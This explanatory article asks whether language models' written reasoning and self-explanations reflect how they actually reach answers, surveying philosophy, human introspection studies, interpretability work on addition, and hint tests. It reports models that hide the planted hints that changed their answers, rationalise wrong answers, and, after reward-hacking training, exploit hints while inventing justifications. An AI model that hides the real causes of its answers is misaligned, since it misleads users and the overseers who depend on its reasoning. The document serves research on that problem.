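# Does a model's stated reasoning match how it reached its answer?

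## What it means for a stated reason to match the process behind an answer

Large language models can give reasons as well as answers. When a user sets a maths problem, a current model usually writes several lines of working before it answers. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, or its written reasoning. If the user asks afterwards how the model reached its answer, the reply is a self-explanation. Both read like reports of what happened inside the model, but they may not be. The model computes with long lists of numbers that the user never sees. It learned to write explanations largely from text in which people explain things, which is rather poor training in how the model itself works, though it does show what an explanation looks like.

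*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the school exercise of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs (the two shorter sides) measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the three sides, that the third side follows from Pythagoras' theorem, that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Its answer of 30 cm is correct.

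A reader can ask three separate things about that reply. Is 30 cm correct? Did the model get there by a sound process, meaning one that relies on considerations bearing on the question and is reliably right? And do the written steps describe the process the model used? In a good pupil's homework the answer to all three is usually yes, so it is easy to run them together. But 5 and 12 happen to be an awkward pair. Half of 5 times 12 is also 30. That is the triangle's area, in square centimetres, and a model that mixed up area and perimeter would land on the right number by a method that fails for almost every other triangle. (For legs of 3 and 4 the method gives 6, and the perimeter is 12.)

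Here are six imagined models at work on the exercise:

| What the model does | What it writes | Right answer? | Sound process? | Does the text match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 13 by Pythagoras, then adds | The same steps | Yes, 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls that 5 and 12 go with 13, then adds | The Pythagoras steps | Yes, 30 | Yes | In part |
| Halves 5 × 12 | The Pythagoras steps | Yes, 30 | No | No |
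| Halves 5 × 12 | "Half of 5 × 12 is 30" | Yes, 30 | No | Yes |
| Uses Pythagoras, slips in the last addition | The same steps, slip included | No, 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Copies a false total from the question | The Pythagoras steps, ending in 32 | No, 32 | No | No |

A marker who checks only the answers passes four of the six. A marker who also reads the working catches the model that openly halves 5 × 12, but not the one that halves it silently.

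### Having good reasons and using them

Whether a person reached a belief by a sound process is an old question. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who follow a trial with equal attention. The defendant is guilty, and both jurors believe this and have good evidence for it. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Epistemologists say the verdict has propositional justification for both jurors, because both have good reasons available. Only Miss Knowit's belief has doxastic justification, because only she believes it for those reasons. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Miss Not could recite the same evidence just as fluently and accurately, even though it isn't why she believes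 he is guilty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common view is that a reason is the basis of a belief if it causes the belief in an appropriate way, but philosophers have struggled to define "appropriate". In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it isn't the person's evidence for that belief. Kevin McCain addresses this problem by requiring, very roughly, that the reason be a direct cause, so that intervening to change it, with other causes set aside, would change the belief. Experimenters apply much the same test when they edit a model's written steps and check whether the answer changes. They also face the problem in Plantinga's example, because an edit can change the answer for reasons unrelated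 to what the step means.

Some philosophers deny that the basis of a belief has to be one of its causes. Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence, and recognises that it does. But the lawyer wants the culprit caught so badly that only faith in the cards, and never the argument alone, could produce the belief. Lehrer thought the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, found this unconvincing, because if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer does not know that the client is innocent. The lawyer's case resembles that of a model that settles on an answer by a shortcut and then writes an excellent argument for it. An argument written to support an answer reached in some other way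 is a post-hoc rationalisation. It may satisfy a user who only wants a good argument, but anyone who wants to predict the model's next answer needs to know about the shortcut.

Even a reason that causes a belief can fail to justify it. Turri describes two men who know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Mr Ponens concludes by ordinary logic that the Spurs will win. Mr Lacy draws the same conclusion from the same premises, but by a rule that lets any two premises yield any conclusion. Mr Lacy's premises and conclusion are fine, but his inference is worthless. Mathematicians use computer-checked proofs to catch this sort of fault.

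Goldman proposes that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on the process that produced it. The process must tend to produce true beliefs (or, for reasoning, true conclusions when the premises are true), a view philosophers call reliabilism. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly meet this standard, while wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce error much of the time. A true belief can therefore be unjustified, as when Goldman's character Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. A reliable process can also produce occasional errors, as with the model that slipped in its last addition. And a person can have a justified belief without being able to say what justifies it. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may be unable to defend the belief, but it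 is still justified. Likewise, a model could reach its answers soundly and be unable to give an accurate account of how it did so.

Goldman himself points out a weakness in reliabilism, which is that the reliability of a process depends on how broadly one describes it. Halving the product of the legs gives the right perimeter for a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, and for one with legs of 6 and 8, so a test made of those two triangles would show a perfect record. But the method is almost always wrong for right triangles in general. Goldman observed that people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he had no exact rule for how broadly, and anyone who picks test questions for a model faces the same choice. The definition of a sound process given above draws on both debates by requiring reliance on relevant considerations as well as reliability. Philosophers frame these debates in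 terms of belief, but for a model one can replace "belief" with "answer" and leave open whether it believes anything.

### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give reasons that don't describe what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered much of the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when the interviewer asked why. When the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

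They also retell an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a clue he had found to be useless. All of these participants credited the useless clue and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Researchers now test language models in a similar way, by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

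Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the cause inwardly. On this account, people will often be right when the real cause is an obvious one. Even many correct reports therefore do not show that a person observed the cause, and the same caution applies to a model.

One limit of these studies is that Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people's reports to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than those reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection properly concerns the process itself. That distinction may defend introspection against the sceptics, but the shoppers were still wrong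 about why they picked the stockings on the right.

Barez and colleagues caution against reading human thought into models, but they still think it reasonable to hold a model's stated reasoning to a higher standard than people's explanations, even if people rationalise. In serious matters, others can question a person's account and check it against documents and other evidence, but users often fail to do this with a model's written reasoning. Training can also lead a model, by design or by accident, to leave its real objectives out of that reasoning. And researchers can examine the inside of a model in ways that would be illegal and immoral with a person.

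### Faithfulness, plausibility and four conditions

The usual terms for this come from work on explaining the outputs of language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

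People therefore cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Anyone who could judge it that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third quality separate from the other two. Under Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), faithfulness also has nothing to do with whether an explanation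 gives a correct argument for the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies and loses some detail. They want faithfulness judged by degree instead, with evidence about which tasks and inputs have explanations faithful enough to use. The model that recalls 13 and then writes out Pythagoras is only mildly unfaithful, because its text misstates where 13 came from but gets the addition right.

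Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into testable conditions. The first, causal relevance, applies to individual steps. If someone replaces a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step had no effect on the answer. Another condition, causal dependence, requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. Their example adds a false line to the triangle question that gives the sum of 5, 12 and 13 as 32. A model may copy that total into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the line, in which case its steps about Pythagoras did not determine the answer.

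Completeness requires the text to include every factor that mattered to the answer. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought can omit most of the internal arithmetic and still be faithful, as long as it gives the important causes and how they relate. The conditions can also fail separately. Suppose a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16, then a few lines later adds 13 instead, without comment, and gets the perimeter right. The step with 16 is irrelevant to the answer, and the text is incomplete because the model didn't write down the correction. Yet the conclusion may still depend on the written attempt.

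The remaining condition is soundness, meaning that the steps meet the proper standards for their kind of reasoning, such as logic or legal rules. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require it, because a model can itself reason badly. If a model confuses area with perimeter, a faithful account must include that confusion, and an account that used only valid geometry would be false. They do want soundness when people hope to take useful guidance from the model's reasoning. The paper is somewhat inconsistent here, since it soon afterwards calls the four conditions jointly necessary. It is clearer to treat soundness as a property of the process and to judge faithfulness by the other three conditions.

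### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest test is to write a counterfactual input, a version of the question that differs in known respects, and compare the model's answers. For example, changing a right triangle's legs to 3 and 4 reveals whether the model has confused area with perimeter, because the area is then 6 and the perimeter 12. An experimenter can also add a hint. If the answer changes to match the hint but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought is incomplete. Outsiders can run these tests on commercial models because they don't need access to the network. The tests are also narrow. Barez and colleagues note that a low rate of mentioning hints is a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate does not show that the other steps affected the answer, or that the text named everything else that mattered.

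Experimenters can instead leave the question alone and alter the written steps. They delete a step, paraphrase it or put a mistake into it, and let the model continue from there. Deliberately changing something to see what depends on it is called an intervention. If writing 14 for the third side changes the final answer to 31, the answer depends on that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The step may have had no effect, or the model may have another way to reach the same result. For example, a model may still give 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the line saying that 12 × 12 = 144. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited reasoning may be so unlike anything the model would write that the odd text changes the answer, whatever the step contributed.

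Other researchers go inside the network and read or change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers with access to the model can record these during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input to the next piece of text. They often then train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict a specific piece of information, such as which answer the model will eventually give. They fit the probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones. If a probe succeeds before the model has written any working, information about the answer was already there, but the model may not have used it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations.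 They may remove a pattern, strengthen it (steering), or copy activations from a run on one question into a run on another (activation patching), and then check whether the output changes accordingly.

An attribution graph is meant to show a whole route through the network. Researchers first break the activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular digit or the name of a city. For one input, they then estimate how strongly each feature influenced the others and the output, and draw the main influences as a graph. The graph describes only that input, omits weak influences, and is only as good as the features that stand in for the network's activations. Researchers therefore check it by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This work is resource-intensive, and Barez and colleagues point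 out that finely detailed methods often scale poorly, while less demanding ones such as probing give coarse results or only correlations.

### How much rests on written reasoning

A good deal of published research assumes that written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the papers by how much they depended on this assumption. GPT-4o judged that in 21.7% of them, a method, safety argument or other central claim would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. Most of these papers used the reasoning as part of a method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% of the 1,000 relied on it for safety or deployment. The share of papers that depended on the assumption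 this heavily was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It was 14 of 35 in medicine (40%) and 14 of 37 in autonomous systems (38%), compared with 3 of 13 in law and finance.

These figures are rough. The team classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other, on a five-level scale, 80% of the time. GPT-4o put ten papers in the dependent class that the human reader did not, mostly because they used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that these explained anything. GPT-4o would be expected to put about 22 of 100 random papers in that class, so with ten in dispute, the true share may be well below 21.7% unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there. The medical figure had extra manual checks, but it is based on only 35 papers, so reclassifying one would change it by almost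 three percentage points.

A medical model might estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a slice of a chest scan and write out the steps behind the estimate. Suppose the model in fact matched the scan to similar cases from its training and then wrote a textbook argument. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would still call the argument useful because it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. But the doctor could learn nothing from it about the patients for whom the matching goes wrong.

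## Addition: the method a model uses and the method it describes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95 in one forward pass, with no written working. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method most people learn at school. The attribution graph for the sum, which traces a good part of the model's internal computation, shows a different method.

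### A rough size and an exact last digit

The graph contains parallel paths. One estimates the sum's approximate size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results identify the answer as 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, describes a further path of intermediate precision that helps determine the sum.

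The researchers call the feature for a pair of endings a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs this intermediate step because a feature switches on when the contributions from its inputs add up to more than some threshold. Suppose a single feature detected "the sum is 5" directly, switching on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them would switch the feature on too. Intermediate features for particular pairs of inputs avoid this problem.

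Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They set the activation of a group of features to the negative of its normal value and recorded what changed. Doing this to the features for a final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91, so the researchers advise taking such explanations of specific wrong answers "with a grain of salt". The evidence that the paths are separate is stronger, since suppressing the rough-size features on the inputs also left the last-digit path intact.

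Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic references, so Haiku hadn't simply memorised the answer to this one sum. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, and Haiku correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

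### The account Haiku gave

Haiku's explanation was "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", with the tens given as 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Because the question in that conversation was worded differently from the bare sum, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for it, working back from the answer, 95, and found the same set of features.

The account is partly right. Haiku did combine a 6 with a 9 to get the last digit, but the graph shows no step that carries a 1 or adds 3, 5 and 1. The tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, which already includes any carry.

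The graph is weaker evidence that a step is absent than that a step is present. The 30 million features behind it reproduce Haiku's activations with a normalised error of about 22%. The researchers also take as given the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from one word to another. The model could in principle be carrying digits in a part of the computation that the graph leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are the successes.

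*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the model-interpretation company Goodfire, tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, using a task that earlier researchers had already partly worked out. GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire found relevant features, but some of the most influential ones favoured large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, unlike the neurons in the earlier account. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds part of the attention computation missing from the method.

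### Sums on circles

Researchers can study open models more closely because anyone can download them and edit their activations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) described arithmetic in such models as a "bag of heuristics", partial rules that jointly favour the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then found a more regular structure in three models of six to eight billion parameters. The activations represent a number by its position on several circles and along a straight line for its size, which together form a kind of helix. On a circle of period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position, as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock face.

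To check that the models use this shape, the researchers reduced the activations for a number to a fitted helix with nine terms and copied that into a run on a different sum. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, this raised the score of the matching answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the full activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. The helix therefore contained most of the information about the number that GPT-J needed. The fit did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so these models probably don't represent numbers with the helix alone.

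In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, that do addition. When asked what month comes six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations arrange the months in a circle, which it could in theory turn halfway round to get the answer. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, and copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. Even when Llama got a month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the copied activations gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of trials. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum to a month.

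The addition takes place in layer 18 of the network, on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number's position on a circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period, so each circle has its own small sum to do. Here is 36 + 59 on four of them:

| Period | 36 leaves | 59 leaves | Sum on this circle | The same sum in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 180 = 180 |
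| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, which wraps round to 0 | 72 + 288 = 360, a full turn |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, which wraps round to 5 | 216 + 324 = 540, a full turn and 180 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 |

The circle of period 100 can give 95 on its own, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly blurred reading could be 94 or 96. The circle of period 2 rules those out because the sum is odd, and the circle of period 10 fixes the last digit. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the same work, gives this explanation for the extra circles but calls the question somewhat open. In one experiment that supports it, Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that deal with odd and even, and Llama's predictions spread to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

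Each circle works separately, without carrying a 1 to another. On the circle of period 10, the extra ten disappears in the full turn, and the circle of period 100 reaches the nineties on its own. Haiku similarly combines a rough size with an exact last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same scheme. The match isn't exact, since Haiku also has features that circles describe badly, such as one for numbers that start with 9.

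Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned to do remainder arithmetic using formulas of this kind. Llama's neurons are well suited to this multiplication because each one multiplies two quantities it reads from the activations. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues singled out read one quantity from each of the two numbers.

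Those 28 are about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of layer 18. When the researchers switched them off, Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the neurons in that part except the 28, accuracy was still 86%.

They also tried steering Llama's answers. They trained probes on plain addition to find the circles, then used the probes to move every circle to the position for a sum they chose while Llama answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March" the true sum is 7, so moving the circles to 6 should make Llama answer June instead of July. Across the tasks, the answers did shift towards the chosen sums, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They think this suggests that the circles alone may not fully override what later layers compute, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling,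 but incomplete". Such a large change might also work through mechanisms that matter little in normal use. Switching off the neurons is better evidence that Llama relies on them, because it doesn't require exaggerating anything in the model.

### Whether models carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that, despite the results above, at least one language model does carry. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to allow for a carry before it has written any of the digits the carry comes from.

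The paper defines a "carry potential" for each digit position. It is the sum of the column totals to the right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column totals 14 and the ones column 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. In 36 + 59, the ones column totals 15, so the carry potential at the tens digit is 1.5 and the carry is again 1.

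A probe on Qwen's last layer identified the carry correctly 96.8% of the time. Another estimated the continuous carry potential, and rounding its estimate gave the correct carry 92.1% of the time. These results show only that the information is present. Qwen's mistakes are more informative because they cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, where a small error in estimating it would change the carry. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt the digits using the probe's column total and the true carry, 96.0% were right, compared with 90.5% using the true column total and the probe's carry. This suggests that the carry is the weaker part of Qwen's arithmetic.

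Wen and colleagues also report a steering test, in which they changed Qwen's output from 4 to 5 by pushing the activations from a typical "4 with a carry of 1" towards a typical "5 with a carry of 2". Cases near a threshold needed a smaller push. In the last layer, though, that direction separates the digits 4 and 5 as well as the two carries, so the test alone can't show that the carry caused the change. They acknowledge that they have not traced a full circuit.

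So Qwen does seem to use something like a carry in long sums, but its method is still quite different from the schoolbook one, in which a pupil finishes the ones column and carries a definite 1 to the next. Qwen appears to estimate how much all the columns to the right will contribute and then round, which resembles Haiku's rough-size path as much as it resembles carrying. The finding also concerns a different model and much longer sums. It weakens any general claim that models never carry and is a reason to keep looking for a carry in Haiku, but it does not make Haiku's account of 36 + 59 accurate.

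### A sound method with the wrong description

Haiku's method is a reasonable way to add. The size of the numbers gives an estimate of the sum, their last digits give its last digit, and together these determine the answer if the estimate is close enough. By contrast, the process itself was at fault when Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a trigonometry problem with a planted answer. The addition method's reliability depends on how well a model carries it out. Kantamneni and Tegmark found number circles in all three of their models, yet on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama scored 98.0%, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

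Even when a model's method is sound, a false description of it can mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59. A model that estimates the sum at 89 instead of 92 could also answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. But 32 + 54 needs no carrying, so the pupil would get it right, while the model could still misjudge the size and answer 76 or 96. A teacher who believed Haiku's account would look for mistakes in sums that need carrying and could miss errors like these.

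Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model describes a method it doesn't use because it learns to explain and to add in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, where people who write about addition mostly explain carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts the network whenever it predicts the wrong number, and any internal method that produces the right number will do. The explanation therefore doesn't have to match the method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says more tentatively that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The idea is plausible, but the addition case doesn't test it. A direct test would change the explanations in the training text and check whether the model's explanation changed while its method of adding stayed the same. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines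 whether further training can make a model's explanations match its computations.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model explains its answer in a further computation after giving it, and that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. It could work from the answer alone. Haiku's explanation requires only the numbers 36, 59 and 95, which are all in the conversation.

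It is hard to show whether an explanation draws on the process that produced the answer. Eftekharizadeh tried with four small models, using a planted cue known to change their answers. In three of them, every promising sign that the explanation used the cue failed a control. The strongest effect came from editing an activation pattern that represented the cue, but a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the comparison had flaws, and Eftekharizadeh leaves the question open. It is also open for Haiku, because the second graph traces how it produced the 95, not how it produced the words about carrying.

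### Was Haiku reporting on itself?

A single short exchange can't settle whether Haiku was describing its own computation or explaining how to do the sum. People who ask how to get 95 often want to know how such a sum is done, and carrying is a good answer to that. The wording is some evidence that Haiku was describing itself, because it was asked how it got the answer and replied in the first person and the past tense, but a teacher explaining a sum at a blackboard talks the same way.

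But if the reply is a lesson in addition, it would read the same whatever went on inside the network, so it isn't evidence about Haiku's method. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that a self-report counts as introspection only if the state or process it describes helped to cause it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the model for computation used both to make a decision and to report on it. If a model carried the 1 but said so only because textbooks describe addition that way, its report would be true but would fail both tests.

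Another reply is that people do the same. *Carry the One (or Maybe Not)*, a chapter of a college textbook, notes that many people find it hard to keep track of the digits when they add columns in their heads, and teaches them to move along a number line instead. Some of them might still say "I carried the one" if asked. People can give reasons for things they never did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and researchers sometimes secretly showed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had picked it.

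The comparison makes Haiku's mistake less surprising, but it gives no reason to trust Haiku's explanation. The researchers could detect the participants' mistakes only because they had a separate record of the original choice. The attribution graph serves as that record for Haiku, but an ordinary user doesn't have one. The comparison also makes Haiku look a little better than it should, because someone who adds 1 to 59 to get 60, and then adds 35, can often remember and report the 60. Haiku wrote down no intermediate number. If it had written out the columns before answering, the written carry might have been a real part of the calculation.

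All of the models in these addition studies are small or old, and newer ones may be better at introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a range of Claude models could detect or control some of their own internal states, and the most capable of them, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. But the abilities it tested seemed to depend on different mechanisms in different layers, so a model could improve at one of them and still describe the textbook method of addition instead of the method it used.

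## Hidden hints: does the model say what changed its answer?

The addition studies depended on access to the inside of a network. Hint tests need only the text that a model writes.

### How the test works

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter keeps only these cases, because the model doesn't need to mention a hint that didn't change its answer. A judge, now usually another language model, reads the reasoning in each case and decides whether it cites the hint as a reason for the answer. The score is the percentage of cases where it does.

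Some switches would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 questions with four options each:

| Answer when asked again with the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 740 |
| The hinted option | 200 |
| One of the other two options | 60 |

Suppose the model credits the hint in its reasoning for 51 of the 200 switches to the hinted option, a raw score of 25.5%. The model also switched to the other two options 60 times, or 30 times each, although nothing pointed to them. So about 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably due to chance too, which leaves 170 that the hint caused. The corrected score is 51 out of 170, or 30%.

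The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only cause a switch on a question the model first got wrong, and a model will often get such a question right on a second try without help. If 80 of the 200 switches happened this way, the score should be 51 out of 120, or 42.5%. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing suitable questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead gave models correct clues to maths problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical.

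### From reordered options to reasoning models

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the researchers put worked examples before the question and reordered the examples' answer options so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, just as the shoppers in the stocking study never mentioned position. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still argued for that answer in detail.

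Those models wrote step-by-step reasoning only when someone asked for it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (April 2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models whose training had taught them to reason at length before answering. These were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There were six kinds of hint:

- someone's opinion about the answer
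- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a black square marking one option, after examples in which the square marked the right one
- question metadata with the answer filled in
- a fragment of grading code that accepted only one option
- a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer

Anthropic reports that Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The models didn't seem to omit hints for brevity, since reasoning that left them out was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned them.

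The researchers also tried to raise the scores by training Claude on harder maths and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its written reasoning. The scores at first rose by 63% of their starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but they levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models by rewarding them for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

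Anthropic points out that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. But models also contradict themselves across related questions that contain no planted hints.

Anthropic later wrote in its reports on new models that recent versions of Claude hardly used hints any more and that the test was no longer informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. Its author used automated research software from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to repeat the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed hints, though much less often when the hint was wrong. All of them also credited wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from models that would have found the right answer anyway, and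 it shrank to 19 points after the author removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

### Why the percentages disagree

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models. They answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of wrong hint. In the 10,276 scored cases where a model switched its answer, the models credited the hint in their reasoning 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to R1 or a more generous judge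 might explain the increase.

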